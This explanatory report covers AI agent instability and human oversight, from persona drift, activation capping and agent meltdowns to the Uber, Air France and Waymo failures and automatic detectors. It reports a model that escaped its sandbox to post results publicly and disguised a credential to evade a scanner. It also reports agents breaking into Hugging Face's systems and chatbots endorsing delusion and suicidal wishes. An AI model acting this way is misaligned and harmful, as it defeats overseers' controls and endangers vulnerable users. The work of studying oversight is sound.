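A chatbot can also drift out of character while its text stays fluent. Developers train it to play a helpful assistant, but the underlying model can imitate many other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation of the assistant character in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

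They wrote instructions for 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions in each role under five differently worded instructions. Another language model judged whether the answers were in character, and the researchers dropped roles with too few suitable answers. For each remaining role, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of the answers. They did the same for the model's normal behaviour and subtracted:

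axis = average activation as the default assistant − average activation across the roles

A response's position along this axis shows how assistant-like the model's activations are. A separate analysis looked for the direction along which the roles differed most and found nearly the same axis in all three models. Pushing the activations away from the assistant's end made the models more likely to claim another identity. Qwen, told to act as a debugger, introduced itself as a software developer with over a decade of experience. When pushed further, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, theatrical prose.

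To see whether drift also happens without such interference, Lu and colleagues used other language models to play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. The chatbots stayed close to the assistant's end while helping with code and writing, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, though neither topic is exotic. Requests to describe the model's inner experience, emotional disclosures and requests for a particular author's voice all moved the activations away from the assistant's end, while practical questions kept them in place.

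Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends more on the user's latest message than on where the model was before, which limits how much the drift reinforces itself. The content of the latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the next response's position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous response. In one conversation, they got Qwen to play a broker of insider information, then asked a series of ordinary how-to questions. These brought its activations back to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeats. In the two-state model, a mundane question gives a good chance of recovery.

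The feedback may instead come through the user. Someone in distress who gets an uncritical answer is likely to go further in the next message, which moves the model further from its normal behaviour. In one simulated conversation, the user mentioned that relatives were worried, and Qwen replied that the user was not losing touch with reality. In another, Llama failed to recognise signs of suicidal thoughts and endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. Such conversations can do serious harm without containing any incoherent text that a reviewer might notice.

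As a remedy, Lu and colleagues propose activation capping, which changes a layer's activations h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it, and τ is a threshold. Despite its name, the method sets a lower limit on the position. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, the difference is 2. The smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the position is 3, the smaller of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2v, which moves the position up to 5 and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

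The researchers set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their collected answers, which was about the default assistant's average. They applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On prompts that use a persona to extract harmful answers, capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 percent. Scores on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed, and some rose slightly. When the researchers replayed the conversations about delusion and suicide with capping on, the models answered more cautiously and encouraged contact with other people.

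Other thresholds and choices of layer reduced the test scores more. The researchers chose the best combination after comparing results, so the reported results may be somewhat too favourable. Capping also left a sizeable share of the harmful answers in place. The four tests did not include fiction, where a strong pull towards the assistant might be unwelcome, although Qwen was still willing to play the insider broker. None of the three models was a frontier model or had reasoning switched on. Capping requires access to the activations and holds only one direction steady, so an agent could stay assistant-like while it repeated the same failed command.

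### The vending machine experiment

Agents act on their conclusions, so an agent with a wrong belief can produce evidence that seems to confirm it. A well-known early demonstration is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which simulates a vending-machine business. An agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and has a sub-agent fill the machine. Each task is easy, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times.

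Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, ended with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who played once for five hours. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that derailed.

The trigger was usually a failed attempt to stock the machine. An email gave a delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told the sub-agent to stock the machine, but the goods often arrived later in the day. Checking again in the evening would have solved the problem, but the agents looked for a more serious one. In one run, Sonnet announced that it was closing the business, found that the daily fee continued, and reported the charge to the FBI as a financial crime. It then answered every reminder to keep working by saying that the business no longer existed. In another run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages writing out its tool calls as ordinary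 text instead of making them.

Derailed runs rarely recovered, but at least one did. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245 and then produced a long stretch of despairing monologues. At message 1,081, it inferred from the date on an old email already in its inbox that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock them. It then made some sales.

The timing of the failures doesn't fit well with an overfull context as their cause. Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its 30,000-token memory filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. GPT-4o mini, the model whose memory size the researchers varied, did worse with more memory.

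These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are now several generations old, so their failure rates are out of date. How the failures developed is still instructive, because the disturbance was an ordinary delivery email and no part of the input was far from the training data. The agents failed because they misread a routine event and then treated their own reaction to it as fact.

### Measuring meltdown by tool calls

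Anyone can recognise a letter to the FBI about a $2 fee as a meltdown, but nobody can read thousands of logs. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, propose an automatic measure based on which tools an agent uses. For the latest five tool calls, they compute the entropy, a measure of variety:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the calls that went to tool i. Five calls to one tool give 0 bits, and five calls to five different tools give 2.32. The measure reports a meltdown when H exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps before. The reasoning is that an agent that has lost its plan jumps between tools.

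Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, and repeated each task three times. Only four models had meltdown rates above 2 percent at any task length, measured by the time a person would need.

| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 to 120 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 4% | 10% | 5% | 19% |
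| MiniMax M2.5 | 4% | 7% | 4% | 13% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 1% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 also did best on the longest tasks. The researchers call this a paradox and suggest that capable models attempt ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral out of control.

The 19 percent is better evidence of varied tool use than of breakdown, because the measure registers a meltdown whenever an agent uses at least four different tools in five calls after a less varied stretch. If an agent splits five calls among three tools, H is at most 1.52 bits. With four tools it is 1.92, and the threshold lies between these values. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it, runs a test and reads the result would meet the threshold while doing its job well. An agent that calls the same tool over and over would score 0, even though Khanal and colleagues count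 such loops as meltdowns. A separate rule in their software stopped runs that repeated an identical call three times within six steps, so the most obvious loops ended early.

The study's success rates are easier to interpret. They fell on average from 76.3 percent on the shortest tasks to 52.1 percent on the longest. For some models the fall was steeper than the researchers expected from independent errors. Qwen3 30B, for instance, solved 75.8 percent of the shortest tasks. If a task of 30 to 120 minutes were like four short ones in a row, the model should have solved 0.758⁴, or 33 percent, of these longer tasks, but it solved 22.2 percent.

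Khanal and colleagues infer that errors persist, so a confused agent tends to stay confused. This is plausible, and the vending machine logs support it, but the calculation doesn't establish it. Suppose a task has two steps, each with a 10 percent chance of failure, and the task succeeds only if both steps do. If the failures are independent, 81 percent of runs succeed. If they always occur together, 90 percent succeed, because the failures are confined to the same runs. Persistence lowers the success rate only when an agent could otherwise have repaired its mistakes. Longer tasks may also be harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first part of the task in 1 percent of its runs on the shortest tasks and 25 percent on the longest, which looks more like initial difficulty than a small error growing.

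On tasks over 30 minutes, giving the agents a notepad lowered the score for partly completed work in six of the ten models and made little difference in the other four. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to the time and context space that the notes take up. They recommend, but didn't test, dividing long tasks into parts and restarting from a verified checkpoint when an agent goes astray. In the two-state model, this outside intervention would raise the chance of recovery.

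### Do long runs fail at random?

If disturbances accumulate, an agent's failures should differ more from one attempt to the next as runs get longer. Hägele and colleagues set out to measure this by dividing error into bias and variance. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose two models each pass half of a set of software tests on average. One passes each test in half of its attempts, so its incoherence is 50 percent. The other always passes the same tests and fails the rest, so its incoherence is 0.

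The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. In every setting, incoherence was higher when models had reasoned longer or taken more actions.

Questions that call for long reasoning are usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared the shorter and longer halves of the attempts at the same question. Average scores were similar, but incoherence was much higher in the longer half. This doesn't show that length causes incoherence, because a model that is unsure may both reason longer and vary its answers. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4, which suggests that models reason longer on their own partly because they are unsure.

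As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their incoherence fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each model then had to continue from its own predicted steps, so its errors could affect later predictions. Larger models ended closer to the target, but the repeatable part of their error shrank faster with size than the random part.

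Based on these findings, Hägele and colleagues expect that when very capable systems fail at hard tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. There are several reasons to be cautious about this prediction.

Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while behaviour becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 0.20 to 0.02 and variance from 0.20 to 0.06, incoherence rises from 50 to 75 percent even though the random error has fallen by more than two-thirds. Part of the link between incoherence and capability may also result from how incoherence is calculated. For a single software test that a model passes with probability p, the total error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so incoherence equals p. A model that goes from never passing a hard test to passing it half the time therefore goes from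 0 to 50 percent incoherence. This equality doesn't hold exactly for the multiple-choice results, which use a different formula. It also can't explain the comparison within questions, where the scores were similar.

Another limitation is that the tasks gave models little reason to pursue a wrong goal, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. They divide bias into failure to follow the training objective and mismatch between that objective and what people want. They believe the mismatch was small in their experiments, but worry that it would cause most of the error in highly capable models if developers specify the objective badly. A consistent purpose can also look like variance. For example, an agent trying to get into a locked building may try a window in one run and the chimney in another, which a measure of outcomes would record as two different failures.

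Ensembling, which averages several attempts, reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left bias unchanged, as theory predicts. This works for answers to questions, but not for actions already taken, such as refunds an agent has sent.

### Long runs with a steady purpose

Accounts of recent long-running models describe failures of the other kind. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a geometry conjecture. During limited use, it did things that existing tests had not covered.

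In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model was running in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to prevent outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and submitted its results publicly.

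In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. A scanner blocked its command because it contained an access credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running. It said in both its messages to the user and its written reasoning that it did this to get around the scanner.

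The model stayed on course for longer than its predecessors and treated the safeguards as obstacles, so neither case looks like an accumulation of random slips. However, OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour acceptable for longer. Both findings make sense if a long run degrades some parts of the state more than others. Every step refers to the task and so reinforces it, but little reinforces a restriction that the user mentioned once, hours ago. A small loss of this kind would make an agent more dangerous without making it less coherent.

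OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that examines the whole run instead of single actions. It then restored limited access. The account is the developer's own and describes a few chosen examples without rates. Some of the remaining incidents, which OpenAI judged minor, seem less purposeful. For example, when every command hung, the model tried to kill all the processes it had permission to stop.

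The Hugging Face incident supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents had acted with a purpose. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

These incidents show that a long run can end badly without the agent's behaviour becoming more disordered. They don't refute the measurements by Hägele and colleagues, who studied how often failures repeat across many attempts at well-defined tasks. Published incidents also probably overstate how purposeful failures usually are, because companies are more likely to investigate a break-in than an agent that drifted off task and achieved nothing.

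Repeating a failed run may not show whether the failure was due to chance. OpenAI replayed the situations in which its model had misbehaved and noted that the model would not necessarily attempt the same thing again, partly because of randomness and partly because nobody could reconstruct the original conditions exactly. A deliberate evasion that took an hour of searching may therefore not recur on the second attempt and be mistaken for chance.

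## How do people lose the ability to step in?

Overseers can miss a problem, misread it, make the wrong decision, or have no effective way to act. The best-documented cases come from road traffic and aviation, where investigators can reconstruct events almost second by second. These cases didn't involve language models, but anyone supervising an AI agent could face the same difficulties.

### The Uber crash of 2018

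On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

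| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
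| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software normally predicted an object's movement from its past positions. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software treated her as a series of new objects, most of them standing still. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

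The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before any hard braking, because false alarms were common and they wanted to give the system time to check the hazard or the employee time to take over. But the software didn't warn her during that second, and the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. When Volvo later simulated twenty variations of the crash with that system on, the car avoided the collision in seventeen.

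The employee had been looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent it. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

A rough calculation shows how much time she had. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs

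20 × 1.5 + 20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 59 metres

to stop, a distance it covers in about three seconds at full speed. She therefore had to notice Herzberg about three seconds before the impact to stop in time, and somewhat later to slow the car or swerve. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time.

The car's motion would not have alerted her, because the car held its speed and lane while its interpretation of the pedestrian kept changing. She could have seen the danger only by looking at the road. Similarly, someone reading a fluent summary can detect an invented detail only by checking the original document, because the detail reads as smoothly as a true one. Overseers therefore need a source of information that doesn't pass through the system, and they have to keep checking it even when it nearly always agrees with the system.

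### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why stepping in is so difficult. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. This usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge cites research on vigilance showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, which keeps the readings normal until it can't compensate any longer. The operator then sees the fault only when it is out of control. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

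Skills fade without use, and a former expert who has spent years monitoring an automated plant may control it like a beginner. An operator also needs an up-to-date mental picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators in manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time, and the plant is probably behaving unusually, so the job demands more skill than normal.

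The most reliable AI systems may require the most spending on training their supervisors, because these systems rarely need a person to step in. Someone who supervises an AI agent that fails once in ten thousand tasks gets almost no practice at dealing with failures.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 travelling from Rio de Janeiro to Paris flew into ice crystals over the Atlantic while the captain was on his rest break. The ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings produce too little lift to hold the aircraft up.

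According to the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French air accident investigator, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

The airspeed readings were wrong for less than a minute, so the crew's response kept the emergency going afterward. The crew could have held a steady attitude and engine thrust until the readings returned. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. It stopped when the recorded speed fell so low that the computer rejected its measurements. It came back when the co-pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to set off the alarm.

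The BEA found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there, yet they had to take over from the automation in those conditions. The misleading warning also contributed. A sudden handover makes a wrong decision more likely, but crews kept control on the other flights the BEA examined in which ice had blocked the same kind of tubes.

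### Do people who supervise AI lose practice too?

A medical study gives some support for applying Bainbridge's argument to AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after they introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may account for part of the drop.

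Programmers who rely on AI may never acquire the skills they need to step in. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. The group with the assistant averaged 50 percent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the other group. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a supervisor of coding agents most needs. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who just had it write the code.

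Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise its coding agent. New users let the agent act without asking for permission in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong.

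That is a sensible use of attention if the supervisor is watching. The number of interruptions doesn't show whether users caught the errors that mattered. As an agent works more freely, its supervisor's job becomes more like the monitoring that Bainbridge thought people did badly. The figures also come from people who chose their own tasks and could usually undo the agent's changes, so they are weak evidence of how well people would supervise an agent in an emergency.

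### The Waymo blackout of 20 December 2025

Even people who understand a problem and make the right decision may be unable to carry it out. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, that 829 of its robotaxis were in the affected area at some point between noon and 23:00.

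Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car first sends a confirmation request to a remote assistant and waits for the reply. The assistant doesn't drive the car but advises it on the safest action, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains. Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution in its early days. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the confirmations worked well in smaller outages and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout.

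Requests spiked around 17:00. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) and the mayor's text messages, published in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), record what happened around that time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 | Traffic signals begin to fail |
| 14:20 | The first fire crew reaches the burning substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
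| About 15:00 | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number, and replies slow down |
| 17:28 | City staff call Waymo's hotline about a car that has stopped an ambulance |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers call about a car blocking a street near a fire, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 17:46 | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about the blocked fire engine |
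| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives its largest number of reports about the cars |
| 20:24 | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations are clear |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The hotline was a second way for people to intervene, separate from the remote assistants, and it jammed the same evening. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city had been warned in June 2025, when dispatchers called five times without an effective response and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text.

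Suspending the service, Waymo's equivalent of pressing a stop button, prevented new rides, but cars that were already stuck still had to get out of the junctions through traffic they had helped to create. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had not cancelled trips at once because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations. The Voice of San Francisco also reports that the utility had been too optimistic about when power would return. Both are understandable reasons to wait, but by waiting Waymo lost the time when the roads were still clear enough for the cars to leave.

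### Did the cars fail, or the people behind them?

People initially suspected the mobile phone network, since a car that can't reach an assistant can't get an answer. LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* includes a statement from a Waymo spokesperson who also mentioned local connectivity. In a later filing, Waymo attributed the slow replies to the volume of requests.

Fortune quotes Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety. He saw no apparent software failure in Waymo's cars and called the event an "operational management failure", because the company couldn't help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

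The cars largely did what their designers intended, recognising the dark signals, asking for help when in doubt and waiting for an answer, but the channel through which people were supposed to help them failed. Most of the numbers fit this reading. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car couldn't proceed without help, and in over 96 percent of them the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, somebody had to fetch the car, which happened at least 63 times according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals.

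However, the cars' design determined what happened when an answer was slow. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith questions whether a system that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, has reached an acceptable safe condition. In the Chronicle article that Mass Transit republished, William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued instead that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without confirmation. The 7,000 crossings make this plausible but don't prove it, because the cars presumably requested help at the junctions where their confidence was lowest.

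The blackout is weak evidence of destabilisation. Nothing suggests that the cars' internal state left its usual range, and dark traffic lights are a familiar problem. That familiarity makes the blackout more worrying as a test of human oversight, because oversight faltered when the problem occurred in many places at once.

### What happens when every system asks at once

The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waymo declined to tell the city the ratio of assistants to cars, so outsiders can't calculate how quickly requests for help could outpace the staff.

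Suppose a company has 20 reviewers who approve unusual actions by its AI agents. Each request takes one minute, so together they clear 20 a minute, and normally only 15 arrive. One morning a large supplier changes the layout of its invoices. All the agents run on the same model and are unsure about the same thing, so requests rise to 60 a minute. The number waiting after t minutes is

waiting = (arrivals − capacity) × t = (60 − 20) × 15 = 600

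after a quarter of an hour. If the reviewers take requests in order, the newest one has to wait 600 / 20 = 30 minutes. The queue also outlasts its cause. If arrivals then fall back to 15 a minute, the reviewers gain only five requests a minute, and clearing the backlog takes two hours.

| Arrangement from the start of the surge | Waiting after 15 minutes | Wait for the newest request |
|---|---|---|
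| 20 reviewers, 60 requests a minute | 600 | 30 minutes |
| 40 reviewers, 60 requests a minute | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 20 reviewers, 30 requests a minute | 150 | 7.5 minutes |
| 40 reviewers, 30 requests a minute | 0 | No lasting queue |

The reviewers could also keep up by spending 20 seconds on each request instead of a minute. That would clear the backlog, but they would skip much of the checking, and a manager who looked only at waiting times would think the problem was solved.

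Unlike this queue, a real one has a limit: a stopped car presumably has one request open at a time, so the number waiting can't exceed the number of cars. But Smith points out that poor sorting and assignment of requests can make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would produce. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so answering requests in the wrong order may not free any cars. Taking urgent requests first would help if somebody could identify them, but a car requesting help with a traffic light may not detect an ambulance behind it.

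When 600 requests have one cause, the most effective change is to recognise this and answer them together. Waymo can now do something close to this by marking a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of confirmations they need. Staff also get an alert when requests about dead signals rise suddenly, so they can act sooner. According to SFCTA, the company said at the March hearing that it had introduced a way to prioritise problems and more training for hotline staff, but it didn't say when it would have more capacity.

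### What the regulators did

New state rules followed on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. The rules also set standards for remote staff and let the Department of Motor Vehicles limit fleet sizes. The blackout was not their only cause, since they implement a state law as well as respond to experience.

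The deadlines address the hotline more directly than the confirmation queue. A company can answer every call in 30 seconds and still have a car that can't move because the street is full. The problem recurred during the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, when better handling of dark signals would have made no difference. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that several robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes despite a virtual boundary meant to manage traffic. Tow trucks couldn't get through to them, and some removals took three to four hours.

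In January, the CPUC asked Waymo about the blackout, and the company replied that it raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's rulemaking. In August, the commission let Waymo expand its service, which covers 18 counties according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026). *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed decision from September in the rulemaking, deals with permits, exemptions and airports and has no section on the blackout.

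### Systems that people simply rolled back

Operators have often regained control of a misbehaving AI system without much difficulty. OpenAI and Anthropic ended the service failures of 2024 and 2025 by correcting or undoing changes to their own software. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users and endorse bad ideas. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

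The company missed the problem at first because the update's answers were fluent and the formal tests before its release had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It recovered because the later steps were easy. It still had the previous version, which it knew worked, and it controlled all the copies from one place, so it didn't need to reach each user. Most conversations could continue with the older model. Bad answers usually caused harm slowly enough that a correction within days still helped, though perhaps not for every user who had acted on a bad answer.

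Waymo had central control too, but restoring an earlier software version would not have turned the traffic lights back on. Its cars also occupied the road when they stopped, whereas a chatbot that stops leaves its user without an answer. An agent with access to a bank account falls between these two cases. Its operator can stop it in seconds and restore last week's version, but neither action recovers money that has left the account.

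Operators can sometimes avoid losing the ability to step in by withdrawing a system while it is still working. In November 2026, Waymo announced that it would pause rides in the Bay Area before a forecast storm (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Cars can then return to their depots along open roads, with no queue of requests to clear first. But operators need advance warning to do this, and they would be unlikely to get it for a truly novel input.

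## Can instability be detected in time?

Operators who get no advance warning need a way to notice that a system has become unstable. Nobody can read a million conversations a day, so they usually rely on an automatic detector. A detector can easily find infinity or NaN, but most of the disturbances described so far involve ordinary, finite numbers, so it also needs a threshold for what counts as too unusual.

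According to Hodge and colleagues, such detectors look for strange inputs, uncertainty in the model, and unsafe outputs. An agent also leaves a record of its actions. Detectors that look at later stages have more evidence of a problem, but they leave people less time to respond.

| What the detector watches | Example of a score | Earliest alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The input | A second model's verdict on the text | Before the main model starts |
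| The activations | Similarity to activations on familiar inputs | While the model reads the input |
| The output probabilities | Uncertainty about the next token | While the model writes |
| The course of actions | Variety of tool calls, or a second model's verdict on the log | After the first actions |

### Watching the input

The simplest input detectors are fixed rules, such as an alarm for any text where one token makes up more than half the total. This rule would catch many of the repeated-word inputs that create false attention sinks, but engineers can only write such rules for problems they already know about.

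A more general method is to have a second language model read the input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on requests for help with cyberattacks. Given a fixed instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6 percent of short attack requests and raised false alarms on 0.3 percent of ordinary short prompts. These requests were malicious rather than destabilising, but detecting either kind means finding a few bad inputs among many harmless ones.

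A detector that reads only the input cannot show how the main model will react to it. Most strange inputs lead to a normal answer or to a wrong answer without instability, so a detector that flags strange inputs will raise many false alarms.

### Watching the activations

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a detector for image classifiers. They trained autoencoders on several layers of a network, using familiar images, and stored the average concept strengths for each class. For a new image, the detector compares the concept strengths z with the average μ for whichever class the network predicted:

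similarity = (z · μ) / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖)

The result is 1 if the same concepts are active in the same proportions and 0 if the two lists have no concept in common. The detector averages this result over the layers and raises an alarm if the average is too low. Suppose the dog class has average strengths of 4 for fur, 3 for ears and 0 for wheels, and the network classifies two pictures as dogs. The first has strengths of 8, 6 and 0 and scores 1 because the proportions are the same. The second has strengths of 0, 3 and 4 and scores 0.36.

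The researchers tested a vision transformer on eight collections of unusual images. The detector's AUROC, the chance that it gives a random unusual image a higher suspicion score than a random familiar one, averaged 92.4 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the best of seven older methods reached 89.4 percent. An operator also has to choose a threshold. When the researchers set it to let through 95 percent of familiar images, it also let through 26.4 percent of the unusual ones.

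The detector generally caught stranger images more easily. It missed 3.5 percent of handwritten digits, compared with 83.8 percent of the images in the hardest collection, whose classes resemble the training classes. This is encouraging for extreme inputs, but Karmacharya and colleagues tested only vision models, and the detector detects unfamiliar images rather than instability.

Another approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Probes need little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. They can also learn to predict failures before they happen, as in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), which studies a model that controls a robot. By default, the researchers labelled the last 20 steps before a failure as warning signs. They labelled steps more than 60 before a failure,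 and all steps of successful runs, as normal. Leaving out the steps in between makes the training examples cleaner, but a deployed probe has to score those steps too.

### Watching the output probabilities

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, looked for signs that a language model's reasoning is breaking down, using only its next-token probabilities. At each token t they compute

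Iₜ = Dₜ + Hₜ, where Hₜ = −Σ pₜ(x) ln pₜ(x)

H is the entropy of the next-token distribution. Khanal and colleagues computed the same measure for tool calls. Here it uses natural logarithms, so two equally likely tokens give 0.69. D measures how much the distribution has changed since the previous token, from 0 for no change to 0.69 for no overlap. An answer's instability strength is its highest value of I.

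On 300 school mathematics problems, instability strength predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 66 to 74 percent for two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Instability strength over just the first 50 tokens was also somewhat predictive, with AUROCs of about 61 and 67 percent in the two reported examples.

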